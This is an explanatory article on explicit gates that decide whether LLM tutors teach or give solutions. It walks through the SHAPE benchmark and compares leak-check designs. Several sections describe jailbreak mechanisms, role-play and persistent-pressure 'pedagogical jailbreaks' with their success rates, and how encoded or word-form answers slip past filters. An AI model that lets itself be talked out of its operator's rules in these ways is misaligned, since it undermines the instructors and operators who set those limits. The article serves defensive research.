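# Explicit gating between instruction and solution generation in language models

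## What is an explicit gate between teaching and solving?

An explicit gate is a step that determines what kind of reply a system built on a language model will give, before the system writes any of it. In tutoring software, for example, the choice is between teaching a student and giving the solution. Developers of general-purpose models use the same structure when they send risky requests to a weaker model.

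*SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear algebra question as a worked example. Two vectors *a* and *b* lie in a plane, each has length 2, and the angle between them is 60°. The question asks for the projection of *a* onto *b*, which is the shadow *a* casts on the line through *b*. The dot product is 2 × 2 × cos 60° = 2, and the squared length of *b* is 4. Dividing the first by the second gives ½, so the projection is ½*b*. A student needs three concepts to solve this: the length of a vector, the dot product, and projection onto a line.

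Suppose two students send this question to the same tutor. One has mastered all three concepts and wants to check a step in a longer problem, so the right reply to him is ½*b*. The other knows lengths and dot products but has never understood projection, and giving her ½*b* would end the exercise just as she was about to learn something. She should get a small question instead, perhaps about how much of *a* points along *b*. The tutor can fail either student, by quizzing the first on things he knows or by doing the second's work for her. Since their messages may be identical, the tutor needs a mastery state, a record of which concepts each student has mastered, to tell them apart.

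### How a chat model chooses without a gate

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before it starts, the surrounding software assembles a context: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any record of the student, and the conversation up to the newest message. If $C$ is the context and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of a reply $Y$, the probability that the model writes $Y$ is

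$$P(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, C).$$

Each token depends on the whole context and on the tokens the model has already written. The formula has no term for a response mode, such as teaching, solving, refusing, or handing over to a weaker model. An operator can write a rule about modes into the system prompt, but this only adds more text to $C$. Most tutors work this way. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) contrasts them with older rule-based tutors, which had an explicit tutoring model, whereas the newer ones have mainly plain-language instructions. The mode therefore depends implicitly on which words are likely, and if the reply happens to open with "The projection is", the student is getting a solution.

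Those opening words strongly affect the rest of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect for harmful requests. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no training in refusal, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the test instructions. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Conversely, chat models that almost never complied did so more than half the time once the researchers had supplied enough of the first tokens of a harmful answer. These experiments used small, older models and tested refusal rather than tutoring, but a tutor's reply is generated by the same token-by-token process. The opening may not be the only weak point, since *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that text inserted in the middle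 of a reply can also redirect it.

Other text in the context can affect whether a model teaches or solves, even when nobody intends it to. Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo has a component that checks the student's mathematics and inserts its findings into the context, and those findings used to include a sometimes wordy section of guidance for the tutor. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) report a live experiment in which they cut back that guidance, mainly to make the tutor faster. The rate at which the tutor gave away the final answer before the student had submitted an attempt fell by 85.5%. They attribute the drop to the guidance having diluted the main system prompt, but this is a guess, since the experiment does not isolate which sentences caused the problem.

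Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that current language models have no built-in mechanism for telling the operator's instructions from the material the models are meant to process. They address this by marking the two kinds of text differently inside the model. Their technique differs from the gating discussed here, where "instruction" means teaching.

### What the gate changes

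A gate is a decision step, separate from the writing of the reply, that selects the response mode. Each mode has a branch, which is the prompt and model that write the reply when the gate selects that mode. A tutor has a teaching branch, which guides with questions and hints, and a solving branch, which gives the solution. In SHAPE, the gate is a short script that opens the solving branch only if the student has mastered every concept the question needs. The script finds that the second student hasn't mastered projection, so the teaching branch writes the reply. The script doesn't use her pleading in this check, although the language model that lists the needed concepts does receive her whole message.

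The difference can be put in terms of the probabilities above. Write $m$ for the mode. Any model's replies can be split up as

$$P(Y \mid C) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid C)\, P(Y \mid m, C),$$

where the first factor is the chance of each mode and the second is the chance of a particular wording within that mode. Without a gate, both factors come out of one network in one go, and the operator can only estimate the first by sampling replies and counting. A gate replaces the first factor with a decision that the operator can log, test on its own, and tie to a record the student cannot edit. The second factor is still a language model. Picking the teaching branch therefore doesn't guarantee that what comes out is teaching.

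The natural comparison for a gated tutor is an ungated baseline, which is the same model with instructions in its system prompt for when to teach and when to solve. In their baseline's prompt, Zhao and colleagues listed the concepts the student knew and the ones still missing. They instructed the model to give the answer directly if nothing was missing, and otherwise limited it to one small question per reply. Both versions of the tutor had the student's mastery state, and the gated version used the same tutoring prompt in its teaching branch. The difference is that the baseline model decides whether to teach or solve as part of following its prompt, while the gated version makes that decision in a separate gate.

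Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, observes that tutoring systems traditionally separated the student model from the selection of hints and feedback, while language-model tutors can combine the teaching policy and its wording in one generator. On that view, a gate restores a separation that older systems had.

A tutoring gate exists to prevent leaks, which are replies that reveal the solution when the tutor should have taught the student. Whether a reply is a leak depends on who receives it, so ½*b* is a leak to one of the two students and a correct reply to the other. Researchers also define leaks differently. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, count a leak when the tutor discloses the final answer. Kadir also counts decisive calculations, and hints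 so narrow that the student no longer works out the key step. For example, a tutor who writes "the dot product is 2, now divide it by the squared length of *b*" hasn't stated the answer but has left the student only arithmetic. Because these definitions differ, leak rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

### Why safety training does not cover this

Developers already use safety tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights so that the model itself withholds certain content. They typically fine-tune the model on example replies and then optimise it towards the replies that human or automated raters prefer. This training shifts the same token probabilities that produce every other reply, so there is no separate step afterwards for deciding what to withhold.

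A jailbreak is a message designed to get a restricted response from a safety-trained model. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, so an attacker can write a message in which meeting the first two goals means violating the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model understands many more kinds of input than its safety tuning covered, so it may understand a request in an unusual encoding that resembles nothing it learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now outdated.

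Students have their own version, the answer-inducing prompt (also called a "pedagogical jailbreak"), which is a message written to make a tutor give the solution when it should teach. Zhao and colleagues classify the effective ones as cases of competing objectives, which makes sense. Safety tuning targets things like toxicity and criminal instructions, but a maths answer is generally harmless, nearly every other user who asks for it should get it, and the developer has trained the model to supply it. Only a paragraph in the system prompt counters this training. This stretches the original term somewhat, since both objectives came from training in Wei and colleagues' account, while here one appears only in the prompt, which if anything makes the tutor more vulnerable.

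Adding maths answers to the list of forbidden content would not obviously fix this either. Kadir notes that what a tutor has to protect changes with the problem and the learner, and that permission can legitimately change within a conversation. The second student, for example, may be entitled to ½*b* twenty minutes later.

The measurements in SHAPE fit the classification only roughly. When students simply asked for the solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running as an ungated tutor, withheld it in 99.05% of the cases where it should have. It still did so in 97.89% when the request was encoded, but in only 4.28% under a role-play prompt. Zhao and colleagues say encoding failed because standard safety tuning already guards against such tricks. That seems doubtful, since standard safety tuning does not forbid questions about vector projections, encoded or not. A simpler explanation is that mismatched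 generalisation only works against a trained refusal, and this tutor had none. Its rule was written in plain language in the context, so a model able to decode the question could also apply the rule to it.

Attacks that exploit competing objectives can also fail. One of Wei and colleagues' examples is getting the model to start its reply with an agreeable phrase, and the same Gemini tutor still withheld the solution 97.18% of the time under this attack.

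### What the student can do

The attacker is a student who can type anything into the chat, read the reply and try again. She cannot see or change the model's weights, and she cannot edit the system prompt or her own mastery state. Wei and colleagues assumed a similar attacker, who also worked through a chat interface and could adapt each attempt to the last reply. Zhao and colleagues considered stronger attackers with access to a model's internals, but set them aside because such attacks take computing power and skill that few students would devote to homework.

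Tutors often reveal the answer when a student keeps asking. Zhao, Knežević and Käser had simulated students press tutors over many turns. Each tutor's prompt contained the correct solution and an order not to reveal it. When the student invented a context in which revealing the answer looked logically or pedagogically necessary, the tutors leaked it in 74% of dialogues on average, after about five turns. Emotional pressure was the least effective of the six techniques, but it still got the answer in 47% of dialogues, after nearly ten turns. A test that sends each tutor a single message would miss many of these leaks. Most of the tutors were open models of modest size. GPT-5 resisted far better in a smaller additional test, though its hints were sometimes too transparent. A student can also collect partial disclosures across turns, which is why Kadir includes accumulation in his threat model.

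Real students mostly use simpler methods than this. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations in four university courses and found that students mainly used the tutors to extract answers. Where the tool was part of the course, they often pasted in the assignment question. One of the tutors would provide answers when pressed, so its students didn't need a jailbreak.

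A determined student can also retype the problem elsewhere, as *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) acknowledges. The paper therefore aims only to make the guarded path the easiest one. Instructors interviewed for *Relying on LLMs* (2026) had a similar worry about study modes that students must switch on themselves. Five of them wanted the guardrails on by default for quiz-solving and for generating written work, because they thought students would otherwise abandon the guardrails.

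## How does the tutoring gate decide, step by step?

The gate in SHAPE compares the concepts a problem needs with the concepts the student has mastered. This comparison is trivial to program, but obtaining the two sets of concepts is hard. SHAPE only tries to work out which concepts the problem needs, and takes the student's mastered concepts as given.

### The graph and the rule

SHAPE, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, represents a subject as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$. Each element of $V$ is a concept, such as the dot product. Each arrow $(u, v)$ in $E$ means that $u$ is a prerequisite of $v$. The graph has no cycles, so no concept is its own prerequisite, even indirectly. A student's mastery state is a subset $s \subseteq V$.

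For a question $q$, let $R_q$ be the concepts its solution uses directly. These have prerequisites, which may have prerequisites of their own, so let $\mathrm{Anc}(r)$ be all the concepts from which a path of arrows leads to $r$. The required set is then

$$\mathrm{Req}(q) = \bigcup_{r \in R_q} \big(\mathrm{Anc}(r) \cup \{r\}\big),$$

and the unknown set is whatever the student lacks from it:

$$V_{\text{unknown}}(q, s) = \mathrm{Req}(q) \setminus s.$$

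The gate is a function that equals 1 when the tutor may give the solution and 0 when it must teach:

$$g(q, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Req}(q) \subseteq s, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues also write this as a product over the required concepts, where each factor is 1 if the student has mastered the concept and 0 if not. One missing concept, however minor, makes the whole product zero and closes the solving branch.

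The ancestors in $\mathrm{Req}(q)$ often make no difference to $g$. If nobody can master a concept without its prerequisites, a student who has mastered everything in $R_q$ has mastered the ancestors too. The ancestors matter more for teaching, because a student who is stuck on projection may be missing a prerequisite two steps further back.

To say where teaching should start, Zhao and colleagues define the teaching frontier:

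$$V_{\text{frontier}}(q, s) = \{v \in V_{\text{unknown}}(q, s) : \mathrm{Pred}(v) \subseteq s\},$$

where $\mathrm{Pred}(v)$ is the set of immediate prerequisites of $v$ within the required set. These are the concepts that the student lacks but is ready to learn. The frontier is never empty when something is missing. To see this, start from any missing concept and, if one of its immediate prerequisites is also missing, move back to that one. Because the graph is finite and has no cycles, this has to stop, and it stops at a missing concept whose immediate prerequisites the student has all mastered. (Zhao and colleagues credit this guarantee to the way they generate student states, but it holds for any mastery state.)

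### The projection problem

The projection problem involves three concepts: the length of a vector (*L*), the dot product (*D*) and projection onto a line (*P*). The paper does not show the prerequisite arrows between them, so this example assumes that *L* and *D* are both immediate prerequisites of *P*, that neither depends on the other, and that every student knows all the more elementary concepts. The first two rows below show the two students who sent the tutor identical messages, and the third shows a student who knows *L* but not *D* or *P*.

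| Mastered | Unknown set | *g* | Frontier | Branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *L*, *D*, *P* | empty | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | empty | solving |
| *L*, *D* | *P* | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 | *P* | teaching |
| *L* | *D*, *P* | 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 | *D* | teaching |

The second student lacks projection but has both of its prerequisites, so the tutor can start on projection immediately. The third student also lacks projection, but it is not on the frontier, so the tutor should start with the dot product.

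### What counts as a teaching reply

Once the gate selects the teaching branch, the reply $Y$ should satisfy three constraints. Let $\phi(Y)$ be the concepts the reply mentions or explains, and $\tau(Y)$ the concepts it is meant to teach.

1. $\phi(Y) \subseteq \mathrm{Req}(q)$: the reply mentions only concepts in the required set.
2. $\tau(Y) \subseteq V_{\text{unknown}}(q, s)$: it teaches only concepts the student lacks.
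3. $\tau(Y) \cap V_{\text{frontier}}(q, s) \neq \varnothing$: it teaches at least one concept the student is ready for.

The tutor satisfies all three constraints by asking the second student how much of *a* points along *b*. Drilling her on dot products violates the second constraint because she already knows them, although the tutor can mention the dot product while explaining projection. A detour into eigenvectors violates the first. Asking the third student the same question would be wrong, because it teaches a concept he lacks but isn't ready for.

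These constraints restrict the topic of a reply but not how much of the solution it reveals. For example, the reply "The projection is ½*b*. Can you see why we divided by the squared length?" satisfies all of them. Zhao and colleagues rule it out separately by defining any direct solution as unsafe when $g = 0$. But a hint that leaves the second student only the final division arguably satisfies both the constraints and this rule, even though Kadir would count it as a leak.

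In the formal version of SHAPE, the tutor also chooses the reply that minimizes a cost function while satisfying the constraints, but that function is never specified. In the implementation, the tutor simply asks about the missing concepts one at a time. A GPT-5 grader approximates $\phi$ and $\tau$ during evaluation, but no program computes them. In the running tutor, nothing checks a reply against the constraints before the student receives it.

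### From the student's message to a branch

The working system has four components and a router between them:

| Step | What does it | Receives the student's message? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the problem into 1 to 6 solution steps and match each to one concept | language model | yes |
| Subtract the mastery state from the listed concepts | code | no |
| Select the solving branch if nothing is left, otherwise the teaching branch | code | no |
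| Write the reply | language model | yes |

The last row covers two components, one for each branch. In the first step, the model must choose concepts from a fixed vocabulary taken from the graph and return them in a fixed machine-readable format. If the output is malformed, the software prompts the model again.

When Zhao and colleagues tested an answer-inducing prompt, they attached it to the question and passed the whole text to every model in the system, so that the gated tutor couldn't do better simply because some component had stripped the attack out. The code steps only handle lists of concept names. In one attack prompt, the user claims to be a mathematics teacher who already knows all the concepts, but this claim can't change the subtraction because the mastery state doesn't come from the prompt.

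The claim can still affect the model that lists the concepts, which matters because omitting a concept has a different effect from adding one. If the model omits projection, nothing remains after the subtraction and the second student gets the solution. If it adds a concept the problem doesn't need, the gate withholds the solution only from students who lack that concept.

This could go wrong without any attack. Suppose the model describes the solution as a series of calculations: find the dot product, find the squared length, and divide. It might match these steps to the dot product, the length of a vector and multiplication by a number. The second student knows all three, so $g$ would be 1, even though the exercise is about the one concept she lacks. The gate therefore depends on the model describing the solution in terms of the right concepts, as well as getting the mathematics right.

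The system also differs slightly from the definitions. According to the appendix, the code subtracts the mastery state from the concepts matched to the steps, without first adding those concepts' ancestors from the graph. This doesn't affect $g$ if every mastery state that includes a concept also includes its prerequisites. But it could make the teaching branch start too far ahead. If the model listed only projection for the third student, the missing concepts passed to that branch would include projection but not the dot product.

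In the code Zhao and colleagues released, the command that runs the gated tutor takes a single model name. The same model apparently lists the concepts and writes the reply, so a weak model would weaken both steps.

### How the benchmark generates students

To test tutors, Zhao and colleagues needed problems with known concepts and students with known gaps. They built a graph of 211 linear algebra concepts by hand, starting from the public topic titles of Math Academy, an online maths course. They took the problems from Big-Math, a large public collection, keeping the 1,786 of its 3,633 linear algebra problems that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Easier problems would leave little to teach, and a small tutor might fail on harder ones for reasons unrelated to teaching. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the concepts each problem directly requires, and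 the researchers settled disagreements by hand. The selected problems use 92 of the 211 concepts, but the released graph contains only 91 concepts.

To simulate students, the procedure goes through every subset of $R_q$ for each problem and treats each subset as the concepts a student lacks. It discards any case where the student would have mastered a concept while missing one of its prerequisites. It marks everything more elementary than the problem's own concepts as known, and marks each unrelated concept as known or unknown at random.

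The three concepts in the projection problem have 2³ = 8 subsets. With the arrows assumed above, three of these are impossible, because the student would know projection without knowing lengths, dot products or both. The other five describe valid students. Three quarters of the problems in the benchmark also have three concepts, and the rest have one, two or four. Over all 1,786 problems, the procedure starts with 12,238 combinations and keeps 9,087, which are the student–question pairs in SHAPE.

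Every problem has exactly one valid state in which the student lacks nothing, so the tutor should give the solution in 1,786 of the pairs, about 20%, and teach in the other 7,301. The benchmark never includes a student whose gap is in an ancestor of the problem's own concepts. It therefore can't show whether a tutor would find such a gap, although finding these gaps is the main reason to put ancestors in the required set.

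The appendix's formula for these states contains an error. It gives the student every ancestor of every concept in $R_q$, including ancestors that are also in $R_q$. Lengths and dot products are both ancestors of projection, so the formula as written gives both to every student, and the third student could not exist. The surrounding text makes it fairly clear that the researchers meant only the ancestors outside $R_q$.

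The experiments used 200 randomly drawn pairs covering 53 concepts, and the paper describes averaging over three runs. The printed percentages suggest that only the ungated baseline was run three times. For the general-purpose models, the baseline's safety and helpfulness scores are fractions of 421 and 179, which add up to 600, or three runs of 200 pairs. Nearly all the gated tutor's scores are fractions of 142 and 58, which add up to 200, or one run. If the gated tutor was run only once, one reply changes a gated model's safety score by 0.7 percentage points and its helpfulness score by 1.7, so small differences between models mean little.

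### The three scores

Let $U$ be the test cases in which the student lacks at least one required concept, and $M$ the cases in which the student lacks none. Write $N_U(\text{withheld})$ for the number of replies in $U$ that withhold the solution, and similarly for the other counts. Then

$$\text{Safety} = \frac{N_U(\text{withheld})}{|U|}, \qquad \text{Helpfulness} = \frac{N_M(\text{solution given})}{|M|},$$

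$$\text{Pedagogy} = \frac{N_U(\text{withheld and teaches a missing concept})}{N_U(\text{withheld})}.$$

A safety score means little without a helpfulness score, because a tutor that never gave a solution would score 100% on safety. One ungated model, Qwen3-80B, came close to never giving one. With no attack, it withheld the solution in 99.29% of the cases where it should have, but gave it in only 1.12% of the cases where it was allowed to. Helpfulness counts any attempt at a solution, right or wrong, and the researchers recorded correctness separately.

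The pedagogy score is easy to misread because its denominator changes from tutor to tutor. Suppose 100 students should all be taught. One tutor withholds the solution from 10 of them and teaches 9, for a pedagogy score of 90%. Another withholds it from 90 and teaches 72, for a score of 80%. The second tutor scores lower despite teaching eight times as many students. Multiplying pedagogy by safety gives the share of all students who should be taught that the tutor did teach, which is usually more useful. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about a few models whose pedagogy score fell slightly after they added the gate.

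A GPT-5 grader judged the replies, supplemented by manual checks. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested and had helped label the problems. The manual checks reduce the worry about a model grading its own work, but the paper doesn't report how often the human and automated judgements agreed.

### What the ungated baseline is told

In SHAPE, the ungated baseline's prompt also lists the student's known and missing concepts, which largely prevents the gated tutor from doing better simply because it has more information about the student. The baseline prompt tells the model to check whether any concepts are missing, teach those one at a time, and then help the student apply them to the original problem. A separate line in capitals forbids direct answers unless the student has mastered the material. Zhao and colleagues adapted the prompt from Google's instructions for its tutoring model, LearnLM,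 and from a widely circulated text said to approximate ChatGPT's Study Mode.

The baseline may even have better information than the gated tutor. Its prompt refers to "identified missing knowledge points", which suggests that the list of missing concepts includes only those relevant to the question. If so, the baseline only has to check whether the list is empty, while the gated tutor has to work out which concepts the question requires. If the list instead covers the whole graph, the baseline has to pick out the relevant entries, and some of the gate's advantage could come from doing that in a separate step.

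Because both tutors use the same tutoring prompt, Zhao and colleagues conclude that any difference in results comes from the architecture. When a student who lacks projection sends an attack, the ungated tutor passes it to a model along with the tutoring prompt. In the gated tutor, the code first selects the teaching branch, then passes the same attack to a model with supposedly the same prompt. If the two calls were identical, the gate could not help this student. Yet safety under attack rose for every general-purpose model they tested, in some cases by a large amount.

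The second call must differ from the baseline in some way, most likely in whether the model is allowed to give the answer. The appendix describes the teaching branch as diagnosing gaps, filling them and applying the result, with no step in which the model may decide that the student has mastered everything and hand over the solution. The released code also keeps the prompts for the two systems in separate files. An attacker can push the baseline to give the answer because its instructions already include that option, which the teaching branch may lack. The extra call that splits the problem into steps might also contribute, if its output reaches the teaching branch. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

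This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because removing an option from the prompt based on the mastery state is what a gate does. But the benefit may come less from the router than from the narrower prompt, so someone building such a tutor should work at least as carefully on that prompt as on the router.

### What the gate takes for granted

Under these definitions, mastery is all or nothing. Real records are usually less certain, and the rule doesn't automatically extend to them. Suppose the software estimated a 90% chance that a student had mastered each of the three projection concepts. If the three were independent, the chance of mastering all of them would be 0.9³, or about 73%, and someone would have to decide whether that was enough. Zhao and colleagues leave degrees of mastery to future work, along with misconceptions and students who have learned an advanced concept without its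 foundations.

In SHAPE, the mastery state is also a fixed input. This causes no trouble in the experiments, which use single messages. In a real lesson, the second student might come to understand projection after ten minutes of questions, but the gate would still return 0 until other software updated her record. Zhao and colleagues suggest using knowledge tracing for this, a family of methods that estimate what a student knows from past answers.

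Using a general language model to make those estimates looks risky. ASSISTments, a maths-learning platform, reports that four contemporary models performed close to baseline when predicting whether students would answer problems correctly, with a pronounced bias towards predicting success. A gate that relied on such estimates would tend to open the solving branch too early. Its decisions could be consistent and easy to audit but still be based on an incorrect record.

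The method also needs a subject whose concepts come in a clear order. Linear algebra suits it unusually well. Zhao and colleagues say philosophy doesn't, because many of its ideas are related without one being a prerequisite for the other. Even school maths is only partly ordered. Learning Commons' *Math Coherence Map*, a dataset that links school maths standards, includes non-sequential connections as well as sequential ones. This type of gate can't use the non-sequential connections, because they don't imply that a student must master either topic first.

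A more debatable assumption is that a student who has mastered every required concept gains nothing from working out the answer. Zhao and colleagues defend it by citing research on deliberate practice, which found little benefit in repeating what one already does well. They add that such a student may have good reasons to ask, such as checking a result or skipping a routine calculation. The assumption seems right for the projection problem but is less convincing for longer problems, where a student can know each concept and still not see how to combine them. SHAPE's graph has no node for combining concepts unless someone adds one, so the gate would give this student the solution.

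## What other forms can a gate take?

SHAPE's gate compares a list of concepts with a student's record, and the result determines which branch writes the reply. Gates in other systems differ in what they read, who or what makes the decision, and what the decision controls. A student can attack a gate only through text that reaches it, so a gate that reads less gives her fewer ways to attack it. If code makes the decision, a developer can predict what the gate will do, which is hard with a language model. The less the decision controls, the more the reply depends on the model that writes it, even when the decision is correct.

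### Tutors that follow a fixed sequence of moves

Tutoring software used state machines long before language models. AutoTutor, a family of conversational tutors, moved through a network of states using rules that experts wrote by hand. In such systems, experts could spend over 100 hours preparing one hour of tutoring. Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan (2024), in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models*, kept the states but had GPT-4 write the script. Their system, MWPTutor, teaches maths word problems.

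MWPTutor keeps track of two things: which solution step the student is on, and how much help she has had with it. To get the steps, the language model writes several solutions with one calculation per step. Software discards those with arithmetic errors or the wrong final answer, and merges the rest into a tree. For each step, the tutor has four moves, always in the same order:

1. The pump asks "What should be the next step?"
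2. The hint names the step and asks for the result.
3. The prompt describes the calculation in words.
4. The assertion states the result.

The tutor moves down this list when the student fails, and on to the next solution step when she succeeds. In the projection problem, the last step is to divide 2 by 4. The hint might be "How many copies of *b* make up the shadow?", and the prompt might be "Divide the dot product by the squared length of *b*." Code checks each line the model writes. A hint or prompt must not contain the result, and a hint must also avoid words such as "divide". An assertion must contain the result. The model has to rewrite any line that fails.

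These checks can go wrong because they only match text. In the projection problem, the dot product happens to equal the length of each vector, so banning that number would also stop the tutor from stating either length.

The state machine also gives the solution to a student who makes no effort, though it controls how quickly. If she answers "I don't know" every time, she reaches the assertion for each step. For a problem with $S$ steps, the conversation should last at most $2 + 4S$ exchanges, or $2 + 6S$ in a version that allows three prompts per step. The projection problem has three steps, so she would have the whole solution within 14 or 20 exchanges. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues designed it this way because they wanted the tutor to get every student to the answer, if possible without telling them.

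The live version calls GPT-4 during the lesson, whereas the cached version stores every line in advance. Teachers can therefore review everything the cached tutor might say, and students have no model to prompt into giving the answer. But the cached tutor is worse at following the conversation, and human evaluators found almost a third of its hints redundant. On 45 harder problems with a simulated student, the live version always got the student to the answer without stating it first. The cached GPT-4 version succeeded on 96% of the problems but gave away the answer on 11%. GPT-4 with a single tutoring prompt never gave it away, but succeeded on only 82%. These figures count only the final answer, so a tutor could state every intermediate result and still get a perfect score.

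StratL, by Puech, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, gives the model more freedom. It chooses a set of intents for each reply, such as correcting a mistake or asking for the next step, and leaves the wording to GPT-4o. Let $H_n$ be the conversation up to turn $n$, $K$ the problem with its solution, and $i_n$ the previous intents. The next reply is drawn from

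$$y_{n+1} \sim p\big(y \mid \tilde{\phi}(i_n, \psi(H_n, K)),\, H_n,\, K\big).$$

The function $\psi$ is a language model that labels the student's state, for example as confused, asking for the solution, or having made a calculation error. The function $\tilde{\phi}$ is a graph that learning scientists drew by hand, and code follows its arrows from the old intents and the new labels to the next intents. Each intent has a short prompt text, which the software adds to the tutor's instructions.

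The rule is fixed, but one of its inputs comes from what the student writes. A student who pretends to be stuck may get the label "stuck", and the graph will then respond as it would to a student who really is stuck. Honest students can get wrong labels too. The labelling model had an F1 score of 0.77 when compared with labels that the first author assigned by hand, where 1 would mean no missed or spurious labels. One student in the field trial complained that the tutor kept asking him to check an answer that was already right.

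Puech and colleagues also tested whether the graph was necessary by letting a language model pick the intents from a written description of the strategy. On a problem with many possible approaches, simulated students tried an average of 2.34 approaches with the graph and 1.34 when the model chose. This result is only suggestive because it rests on three conversations per version. In the later trial with 17 students in Singapore, StratL was better at drawing out several approaches than a tutor with no intents, but this doesn't show that code chooses intents better than a model.

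A newer system, ScaffoldLM, gives the planning back to the model. As Li, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Planning-Guided Tutoring with Assessment-Driven Memory for Pedagogical LLM Tutors*, it generates a stepwise teaching plan from the solution steps, alongside a memory based on assessments of the student. Experts no longer have to draw a graph for every teaching strategy, but a flawed plan can now come from the same sort of model that the plan is supposed to control.

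### Gates that read the draft

A gate can also check each reply after the model writes it and block those that leak the solution. This avoids having to predict what the model will write, but detecting a leak can be harder than checking a student's record.

In the multi-agent tutor of Zhao, Knežević and Käser, one model drafts a reply, a judge checks whether the draft reveals the answer, and another model rewrites any draft that does. The rewritten reply goes to the student, apparently without a second check.

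In the paper's experiments, code first searches each reply for the digits of the final answer. A language model then checks only the flagged replies, to rule out coincidences. If the tutor's own judge works the same way, a draft that says "one half of *b*" in words could pass. The paper also uses the same symbol for the tutor's judge and the judge that scores the experiments. If they are the same, a leak that the judge misses would reach the student and also go uncounted.

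Kadir replaces a rejected draft with fixed text instead of having a model rewrite it. His system first selects one of five contracts, which set how much a reply may disclose. The strictest lets the tutor only ask for the student's next step, and the loosest allows a full worked answer. Let $a$ be the contract, $y$ the draft, $z$ the record of what the student may see and $H$ the conversation so far. In the stricter of two settings, the student receives

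$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } C_a(y, z) = 1 \text{ and } V_a(y, H, z) = 1, \\ F_a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_a$ is a code check for items such as the answer, derived numbers and decisive operations. $V_a$ is a language model that reads the whole conversation and the reference solution, and $F_a$ is the fixed reply for that contract. The more permissive setting skips $V_a$. If either check malfunctions, the student gets $F_a$.

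The loosest contract applies only when an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy gives permission for the current problem. The code rejected all 20 requests in which students only claimed to have permission, and all 20 in which the permission was for something else. The same mechanism can also make a tutor give an answer. In 20 cases where the student was entitled to one, only 14 drafts gave it directly, and the fixed reply supplied it in the other six.

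This guarantees that every draft is checked, but not that the checks work well. On 200 examples Kadir had constructed, the first version of $C_a$ caught 40% of the leaks and wrongly rejected 80% of the acceptable replies. He revised the rules until they made no mistakes on those examples. On 200 new examples with encoded answers, the revised rules caught none of the leaks, because they fit only the attacks they had been written against. The model-based check caught 83 of the 100 leaks in the new set, but a student who can keep trying may need only one of the other 17.

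Kadir also compared ways of choosing the contract, using template replies so that differences in a model's wording wouldn't matter. A selector fitted to logs of student activity did worse than always giving a small scaffold. At least one of three automated judges flagged 232 of the fitted selector's 599 replies, compared with 54 for the constant rule. In Puech and colleagues' tests with simulated students, a tutor that always asked for the next step scored at least as well as StratL on letting students find the key ideas themselves, but it drew out fewer approaches. A constant rule may therefore be enough to prevent leaks, while choosing between moves matters more for the quality of the teaching.

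*FairTutor* (2026) both chooses a model and revises its draft, to keep a tutoring service within a budget. Its comparison on 50 student queries shows why choosing a model is different from choosing a response mode. Using only the cheap model produced seven direct-answer leaks, as did a simple router that chose the model by difficulty. The full system, with an evaluator guiding revisions, produced three. Even the expensive model on its own sometimes leaked answers. These counts are small, but it makes sense that a stronger model would not leak less unless it was instructed when to teach.

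Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested another defence, which they call a reasoning tutor. The model has to fill in a field with its reasoning about how to guide the student, and then write the reply, all in one output. If $r$ is the reasoning, the probability of the whole output is

$$P(r, Y \mid C) = P(r \mid C)\, P(Y \mid r, C).$$

This resembles the formula for a gate, with the reasoning in place of the response mode. But $r$ is not a gate, because it is more text from the same model and no code reads it to select a branch. The model can write "I should not reveal the answer" and then reveal it. Even so, this approach held up about as well as the multi-agent tutor in the maths tests. A developer could turn it into a gate by having the model output only a mode and stop, then using code to select the prompt for a second call.

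Splitting the work into several calls doesn't by itself create a gate. *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues) has a model imagine how a request could be part of an attack, then devise defences, and then answer the original request with those notes in its context. Every request goes through all of these steps and gets a reply from the same final step. Nothing selects a mode, so the defence works by changing the context in which the model writes.

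### Gates inside the model

The gates so far sit outside the model and leave it unchanged. Researchers working on refusals have also put the decision inside the model. With refusal tokens, developers train the model to start each reply with a special token that marks it as an answer or a refusal. This token serves as the response mode $m$, so the software can read $P(m \mid C)$ directly. An operator could, for example, require a refusal whenever the probability of one exceeds 0.3, even if an answer is more likely. A tutor could instead have tokens for teaching and solving.

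MoGU blends two versions of a model, one willing to answer and one unwilling, and a small learned component sets how much each contributes. Because these contributions vary by degree, there may be no single point that an operator can identify as the decision to refuse.

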